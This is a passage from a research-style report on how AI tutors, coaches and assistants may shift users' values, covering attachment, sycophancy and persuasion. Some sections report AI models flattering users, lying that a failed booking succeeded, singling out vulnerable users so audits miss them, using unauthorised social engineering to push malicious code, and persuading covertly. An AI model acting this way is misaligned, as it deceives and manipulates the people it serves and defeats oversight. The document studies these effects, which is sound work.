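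Little is known about what such a tutor would teach besides its subject. *How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026) notes little systematic research into the educational values that AI systems embody. Researchers could give half the students in an economics course a tutor that uses examples about growth, and the other half one that uses examples about fairness. A year later, they could ask both groups questions the course never covered, such as how a family should divide an inheritance. Both tutors would give ordinary lessons, so the risk to students would be small.

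The benefits are easier to establish. Khanmigo cost about $15 per student a year, whereas intensive human tutoring often costs several thousand dollars. In Sierra Leone, where qualified teachers are scarce, the average gain exceeded a year of typical progress. Education also changes what people care about, often in ways they welcome. A student who comes to love mathematics through a patient tutor benefits from that change, even if she didn't plan it.

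### AI coaches

Most people who go to a coach want to change. Motivational interviewing by human counsellors works better than no intervention for alcohol, tobacco and cannabis use, but counsellors find it hard to learn and need continuing supervision. An AI version could help many people who would never see a counsellor, and some users say they like talking to something that doesn't judge them.

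Evidence that AI coaching works is still thin. *New Doc on the Block*, a review of 15 studies of AI systems that use motivational interviewing, found that only five reported direct effects on behaviour. In one, people had fewer cravings and used fewer substances after talking with a chatbot. In another, more smokers asked for resources to help them quit. Other studies measured confidence, motivation or whether people enjoyed the conversation. *Systematic review exploring human, AI, and hybrid health coaching* covers a wider range of programmes, but the outcomes are still health-related, such as exercise, diet, sleep and wellbeing.

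*A Fully Generative Motivational Interviewing Counsellor Chatbot* (2025) reports a trial with smokers, who rated their readiness to quit before the conversation, straight afterwards and a week later, when they also reported any attempts to quit. The main measure was their confidence that they could succeed, because confidence predicts quitting. Someone who comes to the coach already wanting to quit and becomes more confident has the same values as before, and the coach has helped her live by them.

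Coaching is more likely to affect values when a person is torn between two things she cares about. *Can Conversational AI Counsel for Change?* (2025) describes a chatbot for people with mixed feelings about changing their diet. It adapts to how ready they are to change and encourages them to reflect and form intentions. Suppose Anna's family shows affection through large Sunday meals. If the chatbot keeps asking about her reasons for eating less, she may come to put her health above a family tradition. That could be a good decision, but the chatbot's designers chose the direction in advance. Few people would object to a chatbot designed to steer people away from smoking, but a coach that drew out only Anna's reasons for leaving would be taking a side in her choice between a career and her parents.

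This gentle method may not have a strong effect. In the 2025 experiments on British policies, models that drew out people's views before arguing were less persuasive than models simply told to persuade. But those conversations lasted about ten minutes and pursued goals the researchers had chosen, whereas a coach can return every week to a goal the client has at least partly chosen.

People seem willing to work with an AI coach. *Artificial intelligence vs. human coaches* compared single one-hour sessions with a professional coach to single one-hour sessions with what clients believed was an AI coach. Both groups reported a fairly good working relationship. The AI coach was simulated, so the study shows how people respond to the idea of an AI coach, not how well a real one would perform. Over months, attachment to an AI coach could add to its influence.

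### Why children are a special case

A 12-year-old in a maths class has much less choice about using an AI tutor than Anna, who chose her assistant at 19 and could have stopped using it. Parents and schools decide for the child, within any laws that protect minors. In Sierra Leone, the researchers obtained consent from parents and agreement from students, but the agreement was for help with mathematics. Few parents would think to ask what else their children might learn from a tutor's examples.

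Children's views may also be easier to change. Cantoni and colleagues suggest this is one reason the Chinese course had higher persuasion rates than most news media. Paluck, whose listeners were all adults, points to evidence that beliefs are more flexible at younger ages. The long-running surveys of values found the most change among the youngest participants, though these were mostly young adults. This evidence suggests that AI lessons would influence children more than adults, but the tutoring trials didn't test this.

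An adult can compare a lesson with values she already holds, while a child is still forming hers. Suppose a seven-year-old asks an AI tutor why she should share her toys. The tutor could say that sharing makes her brother happy, that it is fair, or that he will then share with her. Each answer teaches a different reason for being good, and refusing to answer would teach her something too. So parents have good reason to want to know which answer their child gets, and to make sure she also hears from people who would answer differently.

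Lessons in life skills raise the same issue. *Artificial Intelligence as a Personal Coach*, a review of the benefits and risks of AI coaching, describes a four-week programme in which adolescents had eight sessions with a pre-scripted chatbot. The sessions covered recognising emotions, resolving conflicts and communicating assertively, and the adolescents generally found the programme useful. Assertiveness is a valuable skill, but teaching it also encourages self-direction over conformity, which some families would welcome more than others.

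A lesson may influence children even when they know its purpose. Chinese students know that the Communist Party shapes their textbooks for political reasons, and they can find other views online, but the new course still changed their attitudes.

Parents and researchers could read those textbooks. Cantoni and colleagues counted the word "election" twice in the old politics textbook and 120 times in the new one. An AI tutor writes something different for each child, so a parent would need a record of the conversations. Even then, a slight slant might be visible only across thousands of them. Such records can be kept. Google and Fab AI analysed all 113,344 messages from the Sierra Leone trial, mainly to judge the quality of the teaching.

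Human supervision can catch some problems. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) describes a trial at five British secondary schools in which expert tutors supervised every message that a Google model drafted for students. A later review of 3,617 drafts found five factual errors and nothing harmful. But a tutor who checks one message at a time could approve a hundred accurate, harmless examples without noticing that they all favour the same values.

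## Attachment, agreement and default opinions in everyday use

In most experiments so far, somebody told the model what to argue for or chose the aim of a lesson. An ordinary assistant has no such aim, but it can still influence its users. The Behavioural Insights Team (2025), a British organisation that applies behavioural science to policy, argues that AI can do this without deliberate effort, and that people and AI systems influence each other. A user may grow attached to her assistant, the assistant may agree with her too readily, and its suggestions may lean one way on questions she hasn't thought about. Experiments have found that all three can affect feelings, certainty or opinions, but none has shown a change in values.

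### A month with a friendlier assistant

The best evidence on attachment comes from Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They used a steering vector to vary how strongly a model sought a relationship with its user, much as a drug trial varies the dose. They chose this over a written instruction to be friendly because users can override such an instruction in conversation.

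As a language model reads a conversation, each of its layers represents the text as a long list of numbers. A steering vector v is another such list, which researchers add to the model's own numbers at one layer:

new activity = original activity + λ × v

Kirk and colleagues trained the steering vector v on about 16,000 pairs of replies, one seeking a relationship with the user and the other avoiding one. Adding v made the first kind of reply more likely, and subtracting it made the second kind more likely. The multiplier λ sets how much of v is added. At +1 the model joked, expressed feelings, claimed experiences of its own and showed interest in the user. At −1 it was cold and formal. When simulated users asked for a different style halfway through a conversation, the steered model hardly changed, while models given only written instructions shifted by about 4 points on a 10-point scale.

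The trial enrolled 2,028 British adults, chosen to resemble the country's population. They talked to a Llama model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, each at one of five doses. Half discussed their emotions and personal lives, and the other half discussed policy. Half had a version that remembered earlier conversations. Another 1,506 people talked to the model only once and answered questions again roughly a month later.

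The table compares people whose model sought a relationship with people whose model avoided one.

| Outcome | Difference (points out of 100) | Change over the month |
|---|---|---|
| Found the AI engaging | +7.4 | Lead shrank from 11 points to 4 |
| Found it helpful | +0.2 (not significant) | Difference stayed about the same |
| Felt that it understood them | +10.3 | Fell in all groups, faster with friendlier models |
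| Felt sad when the week's conversations ended | +6.0 | Rose in all groups, faster with friendlier models |
| Saw it as more of a friend than a tool | +14.5 | No clear change after the first week |
| Expected to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 | Compared at the end of the month |

People gradually came to like the friendly versions less and the cold ones more, yet those with friendly versions became sadder about the conversations ending. Kirk and colleagues describe this as wanting something more while liking it less, a pattern that also appears in addiction. But most of the rise in sadness came in the last week, when participants were about to lose their daily conversations, so it may partly be a reaction to that loss rather than a steady growth in attachment.

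Attachment and appeal both peaked at a friendliness level of λ = 0.5. People liked the friendliest model less, perhaps because a machine that claims a personal history seems false. Kirk and colleagues also scored 100 commercial and open models, and the typical one released in 2025 had a friendliness equivalent to λ = 0.28. Models had become friendlier each year since 2023, moving closer to the level that produced the most attachment.

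At the end, participants learned that the servers would shut down, and they could either leave or spend unpaid time saying goodbye. People who had talked to the AI for a month were about twice as likely to say goodbye (44% did) as people who had talked to it once. The researchers hadn't randomly assigned people to the month-long and single-conversation studies, so other differences between the groups may have contributed.

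For 23% of participants, sadness about the conversations ending rose while liking fell. For every 23 people who used a relationship-seeking model instead of a relationship-avoiding one, about one more person showed this pattern. These figures use only the direction of each trend, so they include people who changed very little. A month with the friendly models had no detectable effect on loneliness or emotional health. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) describes a review of 12 studies, which concludes that people form meaningful bonds with chatbots and robots but that the evidence does not show true psychological attachment or a distinct addiction.

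The friendly models did change one general belief. After a month, people who had used them were 4.9 points more inclined to think that AI systems are really conscious and have feelings. A single conversation had no such effect. Nobody had argued for this view, though a model that talks about its feelings comes close to doing so. If Anna came to believe that her assistant could suffer, she might start worrying about how people treat it. Her moral standard would not have changed, just as it didn't when she learned that fish feel pain.

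Participants easily noticed when the AI remembered past conversations, but this didn't make it more engaging or likeable, and it had only small effects on whether they saw the AI as a friend or as conscious. A month of memory therefore doesn't seem to create much of a bond by itself. These findings don't show whether memory helps a model choose better arguments.

### Does attachment make people easier to persuade?

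Kirk and colleagues have not shown that it does. Each week, participants also discussed a moral dilemma with the AI and talked about giving part of a £5 bonus to charity, but the researchers have reserved those results for a separate paper.

Other research suggests that friendliness can make an assistant less persuasive. In *Personalized to Persuade*, Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026) asked 407 people whether an invented city should approve a risk budget that experts had recommended for its flood barriers. An assistant then gave everyone the same arguments against the experts. Some versions added greetings, praise and emojis, analogies from the participant's work or hobbies, or both. The plain version was the most persuasive. Adding either warmth or personal analogies made the assistant less effective at lowering people's confidence in the experts, but adding both made it about as effective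 as the plain version. In every version, most people who had first approved the budget changed their minds.

People who trusted the assistant more were also more persuaded, but they rated their trust after the conversation, so being persuaded may have made them trust it more. Using a few emojis in one session is also a poor way to study the effects of a bond that develops over months.

Some companion chatbots already use attachment to pressure users to stay in the relationship. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026), a diary and interview study of 16 people who use AI companions, describes companions that said they needed their users and made their love conditional on the user's commitment. One constantly asked its user to reassure it that she loved it. Participants felt pressure to comfort the companion and to stay. The study is too small to show how common this is, and the pressure was about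 leaving the relationship, not politics or morals. Boles (2026) also reports in *Chatbot attachment issues* that some users grieve when a company updates a companion's personality, so they value the bond enough for a threat to it to influence them.

An experiment could directly test whether attachment to an AI makes it more persuasive. Participants would use either a friendly or a cold model for a month. Half of each group would then hear an argument from their own AI, and the other half would hear the same argument from an unfamiliar one. If attachment does help to persuade, the familiar AI's advantage should be larger among people who used the friendly model.

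The test would have to be short, because a new AI may soon feel familiar. Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Companionship Develops*, had 110 users of AI companions talk once a week to a generic chatbot. From the third week, the users began to see it much as they saw their own companions. They may have transferred expectations from their companions to the chatbot. If so, a company could benefit from an attachment that its own product didn't create.

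### How approval produces agreement

In Kirk's tests, adding more of the friendly steering vector also made the model more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to agree with or flatter the user. Across a range of doses slightly wider than in the trial, its score on a sycophancy test rose from 37% to 89%. Companies don't need a steering vector to get this result, because ordinary training on people's approval can produce it:

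1. A model writes two replies to the same message.
2. A person chooses the one she prefers.
3. A reward model learns from many such choices to predict which replies people will prefer.
4. Further training makes the original model more likely to write replies with high scores.

Suppose that people choose the more agreeable of two otherwise equal replies 60% of the time. A reward model of the usual kind will then score agreeable replies higher by ln(0.6 ÷ 0.4), or 0.41. In a standard form of the last step, the best the model can do is to follow this rule:

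new probability of a reply ∝ old probability × e^(score ÷ β)

Here β is the penalty for departing from the original model. If the model used to agree half the time and β is 0.5, it will now agree 69% of the time. If β is 0.1, it will agree 98% of the time. A mild preference for agreement among users can therefore make the model agree almost every time. Real training is more complicated because companies also reward accuracy and may penalise flattery, but they can still produce a flattering model without intending to.

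*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) gives a simple example of chatbots' tendency to agree with users. A chatbot will probably agree with someone who asks whether films are getting longer, and also with someone who asks whether they are getting shorter.

Kirk's results point to a further problem with training of this kind. People usually give their approval after a single exchange, and at that stage the friendly model led by 11 points. A company that collected ratings after 20 conversations would have found a lead of only 4 points.

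### What agreement does to a quarrel

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, measured how often 11 models endorsed what users had done. One test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. For all 2,000, forum members had voted yes. On average, the models disagreed with that verdict in 51% of cases. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* gives the example of someone who had left rubbish in a park that had no bins. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the models' leniency, because any independent judge would disagree with the forum on some close cases. But the models also endorsed 47% of a separate set of actions that were harmful, deceptive or irresponsible.

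Cheng and colleagues then ran two experiments on the effects. In one, 804 people imagined themselves in a conflict and read an AI reply that either backed them or told them they were wrong. In the other, 800 people talked with an AI for eight rounds about a quarrel from their own lives. The table shows how much difference the sycophantic version made on scales from 1 to 7.

| | Imagined conflict | Own conflict |
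|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.04 | +1.04 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.45 | −0.49 |

The effects for people's own quarrels would be about 17 and 8 points on a 100-point scale. Participants also rated the sycophantic replies as higher in quality, trusted the AI more and were more willing to use it again. Training on their ratings would make the next model more sycophantic.

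The experiments compared an AI that agreed with people to one that disagreed, not to having no conversation. Some of the difference may come from the disagreeing AI persuading people that they had been at fault, which might be a good thing. The researchers also measured people's intentions straight after the conversation, not whether they apologised.

One possible reason for the effect is that the sycophantic AI mentioned the other person less often and said less about their point of view. Suppose Anna misses her father's birthday to finish a project and asks her assistant whether she was wrong. If it talks only about how hard she has been working, she may feel justified without deciding that work matters more than family. After fifty such conversations she might come to believe that it does, but no experiment has tested this.

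### Certainty without evidence

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments in which 3,285 people discussed political topics with chatbots that either agreed with them or challenged them. The experiments covered four topics and four language models. On gun control, for example, participants first said how much they supported it and how certain they were (Tech Policy Press, *What research says about AI sycophancy*). Brief conversations with agreeable chatbots made people's views more extreme and more certain, while disagreeable ones had the opposite effect. The agreeable chatbots also led people to rate themselves further above average on qualities such as intelligence. Participants preferred the agreeable chatbots and tended to see them as unbiased.

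Rathje and colleagues found that sycophantic chatbots made views more extreme by presenting one-sided facts, while people enjoyed the conversations because they felt validated, according to PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average*. A company that removed the compliments but kept the one-sided facts might therefore make its assistant less pleasant without making users less certain. The result also fits the experiments on British policies, in which supplying facts was the most persuasive strategy, though a sycophantic model supplies facts that support the user's existing view.

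Even careful thinkers can be misled by a sycophantic AI. United Nations University's *The echo chamber in your pocket* describes a mathematical model in which a person who updates her beliefs perfectly in response to evidence can still grow falsely confident when the AI affirms each bolder version of her idea.

A simpler calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose Anna thinks there is a 50% chance that a friend has treated her unfairly. She assumes that her assistant is twice as likely to agree with her if she is right as if she is wrong, and that each agreement is independent. By Bayes' rule, each agreement then doubles the odds, so after five the odds are 32 to 1 and her confidence is 97%. But if the assistant would have agreed whether or not she was right, its agreement was not evidence, and her confidence should have stayed at 50%. In practice she would probably notice that it was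 repeating itself well before the fifth time.

These experiments show that agreement can strengthen an opinion or a favourable view of oneself, but none of them measured values or followed people for months. An assistant that keeps agreeing would probably also make values harder to change, because it would rarely give its user a reason to question them.

### Models that learn whom to manipulate

Training a model on user approval can produce worse behaviour than flattery. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained models on approval from simulated users in settings such as therapy-style conversation and help with bookings. The models learned to manipulate and deceive those users to win approval. A booking assistant, for example, could earn a good rating by telling the user that a failed booking had gone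 through.

The researchers then made only a small share of the simulated users vulnerable to manipulation. Even when the share was 2%, models learned to identify and manipulate those users while treating the rest properly. A company that checked 100 random conversations would find only about two with such users, and might well conclude that its model was safe.

Language models played all the users, and the researchers decided in advance which of them would reward bad advice. The study therefore shows what training can teach a model if some people reward bad advice, but doesn't estimate how many real people do. It also trained models on user approval much more directly than companies normally describe doing. Still, the model could target vulnerable users without being told who they were, because it could work that out from the conversation. This fits the AI Security Institute's finding that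 models can infer hidden facts about people.

Models can also manipulate people when nobody is rating them. The AI Security Institute reports that in the summer of 2026, a model working on a cyber security challenge used social engineering, without permission, to try to get the human maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code. The maintainer's opinion mattered only as a means of solving the challenge. A sycophantic model may likewise change a user's beliefs as a side effect of seeking her approval. If it also changes what she approves of, her later ratings can't show whether the change was good for her.

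### Assistants that lean one way

An assistant can influence people without responding to their views. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, while others had a GPT-3-based assistant that suggested how to continue their sentences and that the researchers had set to favour one side. People with the assistant were about twice as likely as those who wrote alone to write a post that agreed with it. They also moved towards its position in a survey afterwards.

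People may have accepted suggestions to save effort and then adjusted their opinions to match what they had written, similar to how the self-persuasion experiments on benevolence worked. Or they may have learned something new from the suggestions.

In *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues studied 2,582 people who wrote about contested public questions. Attitudes again moved towards the assistant's position, and the information in the suggestions didn't fully account for the shift. Most participants noticed neither the slant nor its effect on them, and warning them about the slant didn't remove the effect.

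The researchers in both studies chose the assistant's slant, so the results show what effect a biased assistant can have but don't measure how biased ordinary assistants are. Both studies measured attitudes soon after a single writing task. In the British experiments, most of the changes in opinion produced by one conversation had faded within months, and these may fade too. But someone who writes with the same assistant every day gets a new suggestion each time.

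Tomaino began his research by asking whether AI's biases could eventually become ours. He found that people argue back less with a machine, which suggests one way this could happen. People may argue even less with autocomplete, because a suggestion that finishes your own sentence hardly looks like someone else's opinion.

### Do shared assistants make people more alike?

If millions of people use assistants with the same leanings, their writing should become more similar. Padmakumar and He (2023), in *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?*, tested this by having people write argumentative essays alone, with GPT-3, or with InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained on human feedback. Essays written with InstructGPT were more similar to one another than those written alone, while GPT-3 had no significant effect. Training on human feedback may therefore make a model's suggestions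 more uniform as well as more agreeable.

However, the essays had become more alike mainly because of the words InstructGPT contributed. The parts that people wrote themselves were as varied as before, so there was no sign that the writers themselves had become more alike.

AI suggestions can move people's writing toward the style of another culture. Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2025), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, had 118 people in India and the United States write on cultural topics with and without AI suggestions. With suggestions, the Indian participants' writing became more like the Americans'. This isn't evidence of a change in values, since a person can describe a festival in an American style and still celebrate it for the same reasons. But readers learn what is normal partly from what other people write. The Rwandan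 radio drama changed people's answers about norms more than their beliefs, and a gradual loss of local ways of describing family or duty could conceivably do something similar.

### When models learn from the people they have influenced

Much of what people write with AI ends up online, where companies collect text to train new models. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) proposes that this creates a feedback loop. Models learn people's beliefs from their writing and repeat those beliefs to users. The users become more confident in the beliefs and express them in their own writing, which the next models learn from. Over many rounds, beliefs would become less diverse, and a false one could become very hard to correct.

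Qiu and colleagues support the idea with a mathematical model, simulations with language models as the participants, and records of real conversations with GPT models. The simulations show that the loop can reduce diversity, but not that it does so among people, because the result depends on how much the simulated users trust the AI and how little they hear from other sources. Real users also learn from their families, jobs and newspapers, and they sometimes discover that a belief is wrong when acting on it goes badly.

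In the records, the diversity of ideas in conversations dropped suddenly after new versions of GPT came out, and stayed lower. This fits the hypothesis, but there are other possible explanations. A new version may attract different users or be better at different tasks, such as programming. It may also answer in a more uniform style, which could make users' messages more uniform too, since they partly follow its answers. A sudden drop on release suggests a change in the model more than a slow change in users' beliefs. What people discuss with a chatbot is also a poor guide to what they believe, let alone what they value.

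This feedback loop is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect and stronger for some links than others. The writing experiments show that a model's slant can enter people's text and, at least briefly, their opinions. Companies train models on recent internet text, some of which people wrote with AI. But nobody has traced an opinion from a model to its users, into their writing, and back into a later model in a stronger form. Researchers could look for this by comparing topics on which successive models lean the same way with topics on which they don't, and then surveying people who use AI heavily and people who rarely do.

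### Pulling people apart and together

Sycophancy makes users surer of what they already think, while an assistant's default opinions move different users towards the same view. A sycophantic assistant agrees with Anna that her career comes first and with her cousin that family does. Which effect is stronger probably depends on whether the user has revealed an opinion. Anna has told her assistant a great deal about her parents, so it has something to agree with. If she asks it to draft a paragraph on genetically modified crops, which she has never thought about, its default opinion is likely to matter more.

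A small calculation shows how default opinions and sycophancy could combine. Suppose two people's support for a policy is 20 and 80 out of 100, and the assistant leans towards 60. In each round, the default moves each person 5% of the way towards 60, while sycophancy increases her distance from the midpoint of 50 by 5%. These rates are invented. The table shows the result after ten rounds.

| Influence | Person who started at 20 | Person who started at 80 | Gap between them |
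|---|---|---|---|
| Default only | 36 | 72 | 36 |
| Sycophancy only | 1 | 99 | 98 |
| Both | 25 | 85 | 60 |

With both influences, the two people are as far apart as when they started, but each person's support for the policy has risen by 5 points. The person who started at 80 is now further from the assistant's position of 60. A survey that measured only how divided people were would show no change. The calculation assumes that nothing fades between rounds, which the follow-up studies contradict, and that both influences act on everyone equally. To estimate the real rates, researchers would have to follow the same people through months of ordinary use and measure both how certain they become and which way their opinions move.

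## From individual effects to a changed population

A conversation with an AI can move the people who have it by 10 points and still leave a country's average opinion almost where it was. The change in the average depends on how many people the AI reaches, how many of them meet its message, how far the message moves each one, how much of the effect survives, and how much of it rival influences cancel. As a rough formula:

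average change = reach × exposure × effect × survival × (1 − cancellation)

Suppose 40% of adults use the same assistant, and 60% of those users encounter its argument for a policy. The argument moves the views of those who encounter it by 10 points, about as much as a conversation did in the British experiments. A month later, 40% of the effect remains, and rival influences cancel half of that. The average view among all adults then moves by 0.4 × 0.6 × 10 × 0.4 × 0.5, or about half a point. Because the factors multiply, one very small factor makes the whole effect small.

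The formula is crude. Exposure and effect aren't independent, because people who come across political messages often follow politics closely and have firm views. People also pass on what they hear, which could increase the total effect. Most experiments pay everyone in the treated group to have the conversation, so they measure only the effect on each person.

### Eight weeks of stealth persuasion

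Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) also measured exposure in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built an assistant much like ChatGPT, with web search, voice and a phone app, and emailed nearly 5 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, of whom 4,423 enrolled. Participants had four weeks to get used to the assistant, and those who already used AI could import a file of their preferences.

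In August 2026 the researchers randomly divided 3,160 active users into three groups. For eight weeks, 1,422 people had an assistant that used stealth persuasion, slipping arguments for a position into ordinary help without disclosing the aim. Another 1,106 had an unmodified assistant. The remaining 632 also had an unmodified assistant, but at the end they had a single conversation with a chatbot that argued openly against their view (overt persuasion).

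The subject was universal basic income, a regular, unconditional payment to everyone. Velez and colleagues expected this to be an easy test for the persuader, because few Americans have settled views on the policy and it can be mentioned in answers to everyday questions about work and money. AI companies might also have a reason to promote it, as a response to jobs lost to AI.

Suppose Anna opposed a basic income and asked such an assistant how to budget for a month between jobs. It would help her, then perhaps add a sentence or two about how a basic income could cover gaps like hers. Its hidden instruction allowed this at most once per conversation, and only where it fitted naturally. When a user supported the policy, the assistant argued against it.

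The assistant had few openings to bring up basic income, even though the researchers paid participants to have at least ten conversations a week. After five weeks, only a third of the stealth group had seen it mentioned. The researchers then added an economics story to everyone's daily news digest and suggested economic topics on the home page. By the end, 60% had seen basic income mentioned at least once, but the assistant had raised it in only about 3.4% of conversations.

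| | Eight weeks of stealth persuasion | One overt conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in attitude to basic income (standard deviations) | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Margin of error | 0.00 to 0.07 | 0.31 to 0.41 |
| Shift in support for $1,500 a month (percentage points) | 1 | 21 |
| Margin of error | −1.6 to 3.7 | 16.9 to 24.9 |

If the standard deviation is 25 points, the two effects on attitude would be about 0.9 and 9 points on a 100-point scale. The overt result is close to what the British experiments found. Both figures describe attitudes to a policy. One of the three questions was whether every citizen should have enough to live on "whether or not they work", which is close to a general principle, but the main results combine it with the other two.

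### Few openings and brief arguments

The stealth average includes the 40% of participants who never encountered the subject. If they didn't change, the average effect on the rest was 0.034 ÷ 0.60, or about 0.057 standard deviations. Velez and colleagues made a stricter calculation, counting only people to whom the assistant had argued its assigned side. The hidden instruction raised the share of such people by 51 percentage points, which implies an average effect on them of 0.068 standard deviations.

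Both figures are less than a fifth of the effect of an overt conversation. The shortage of opportunities to deliver the message therefore accounts for only about a twofold difference between stealth and overt persuasion, and the remaining fivefold difference comes from the message's weaker effect on people who encountered it. This weaker effect was not due to the models' persuasive ability, since in a separate survey before the trial, a single conversation about basic income moved people by 0.56 standard deviations with DeepSeek V3.2, the assistant's default model, and 0.82 with Claude Sonnet 5, the other option.

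The stealth effect was probably weak in large part because the messages were short. The sentences about basic income ran to a median of 54 words per conversation in the stealth group and 212 in the overt one, and the British experiments suggest that people respond to a large amount of information. Timing may matter too, because the overt group answered straight after talking. The stealth effect was 0.099 among people who had an opening for the subject in the 24 hours before the final survey, and 0.059 among those with an opening in the previous week. An effect that fades quickly would produce this pattern, but the comparison is only suggestive because people's own choice of topics determined which group they fell into.

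If each person who chose an overt conversation moved by 0.36, about 9% of users would have to choose one to produce the same average shift of 0.034 (0.034 ÷ 0.36). This assumes that people who choose to have a political argument respond like people who were paid to have one. They may well respond less, since they probably care more about politics.

Getting 9% of users into a real argument about one particular policy looks difficult unless the AI company starts the argument itself. Velez and colleagues cite an analysis by Anthropic, the company behind Claude, from the last week of September 2026. Elections and voting made up 0.51% of American conversations with Claude, and requests for advice on how to vote made up 0.01%. The share of users who discussed the election must be larger, because one user can have many conversations. If each user had 80 conversations, each with an independent 0.51%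 chance of touching on the election, about a third of users would have at least one that did. The true share is lower because a few enthusiasts account for many of these conversations. It also includes people who only want to know something like when the polls close, not to debate a policy.

Users might not put up with that. After the overt conversation, people were far more likely to call the chatbot biased. Even the stealth group rated their assistant as slightly more biased than the control group did, and were 0.11 standard deviations less willing to keep using it. They didn't use it measurably less during the trial, though, so the only evidence of a commercial cost is what people said they would do.

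The trial may overstate what a company could achieve in secret, given the payments, the easy subject and the added economic prompts. It may also understate this, because the instruction was restrained, nobody had trained the models to persuade, and participants knew they might meet persuasive content. A company could also favour certain sources, or lean one way on hundreds of subjects. The result is good evidence that gently pushing one policy for two months does little, but much weaker evidence about the effect of using an assistant with a consistent outlook for ten years.

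### What repetition adds

Suppose Anna has a conversation about the carbon tax every month. Each one moves her by 10 points, and 40% of whatever shift she has built up survives until the next, roughly the share that survived a month in the British follow-up. Then:

shift after this conversation = 10 + 0.4 × shift after the last one

Her shift goes from 10 points to 14, then 15.6, then 16.2, and levels off at 10 ÷ (1 − 0.4), or about 17. At that level, 10 points fade each month and the next conversation restores them. The limit depends heavily on how much of the shift survives each month.

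| Share surviving each month | Shift levels off at (points) | Left three months after the conversations stop (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 12.5 | 0.1 |
| 40% | 16.7 | 1.1 |
| 60% | 25.0 | 5.4 |
| 80% | 50.0 | 25.6 |

The calculation assumes that every conversation works as well as the first, that the same share of the effect fades each month, that Anna starts low enough on the scale to have room to move, and that nobody argues the other side. The first assumption looks the most doubtful, because she will have already heard the best arguments. If each conversation had half the effect of the previous one, her shift would go from 10 points to 9, then 6 and then 4, so repetition would never move her further than the first conversation did. But practice could make the new view habitual, and less of the shift might then fade.

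A pilot for the basic income trial gives another estimate of how much of an effect lasts. For just over a week in July 2026, Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media's effects on mental health with the assistant, which either praised those effects or gave a balanced account. The one-sided version moved attitudes by 0.17 standard deviations. Three weeks later the effect was 0.10, and after nine weeks it was 0.03, too small to distinguish from zero. The three-week figure implies that a little under half of the effect would remain after a month. The effect on one belief lasted longer than the rest. After eight weeks, people who had used the one-sided version were still about 0.1 standard deviations less inclined to agree that scientists consider social media harmful.

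In the main trial, the effect showed no clear upward trend over seven weekly surveys. The estimated difference between the stealth group and the others stayed between −0.020 and 0.023 standard deviations. The researchers also used people's earlier conversations to predict who would offer the most openings for persuasion. The top third went on to have 1.87 persuasive conversations on average, compared with 0.78 for the bottom third, but their views did not shift more than the bottom third's.

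This counts against the idea that faint hints steadily add up. It doesn't test the monthly example, because 1.87 conversations in eight weeks is about one a month, and each contained only a sentence or two of argument. The weekly surveys had margins of error of nearly 0.04 either way, so they could have detected a tiny effect only if repetition had multiplied it several times over.

### Attention and the 2026 midterms

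The trial supports an argument sceptics had already made. Tadepalli points out that people in experiments have agreed to pay attention and tend to trust the AI by default, whereas a canvasser must first get someone to listen. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, also considers it easier to make AI persuasive than to get people's attention.

The cost of reaching people limits how much money AI can save a campaign. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) accounts for both getting people to receive a message and getting them to accept it. Simon gives its estimate as $48 to $75 per persuaded voter for AI, compared with $100 for traditional methods. A chatbot's messages cost very little to produce, so most of the AI figure is presumably the cost of getting people to read them.

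Predictions that AI would have a large effect on elections have failed before. PolitiFact found that the expected flood of AI misinformation did not arrive in the 2024 American elections, when most falsehoods spread by older methods. In the 2026 midterms, campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads, over 3,000 times the 2024 figure, and 90% of the ads came from groups affiliated with the Republicans, according to Deck (2026) in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*. Tadepalli argues that if AI messages were changing minds, Republicans should have gained from a late swing that the polls partly missed. Instead, the Democrats beat their polls by an average of 3.5 points, according to Morris (2026) in *The bad news — and good news — about how the polls did*.

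That is a weak test. Total ad spending on the elections passed $7 billion, according to the Wesleyan Media Project's *Ad Spending Up Sharply in Senate Races* (2026), so AI-generated ads made up less than 3% of it. Like any other ad, an AI-generated one also can't answer a viewer's objections. Morris attributes most of the polling miss to pollsters' assumptions about who would vote, not to voters changing their minds.

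Rival influence also makes the effect of AI ads harder to measure. In late October, 93% of the money spent on ads in Georgia's Senate race favoured the Democrats, whose candidate beat the polls by almost 10 points. But in Texas only a third of the money did, and the polls were off by about 9 points. The midterm results make an enormous effect from AI ads unlikely, but the races differed in too many ways to tell a small effect from none.

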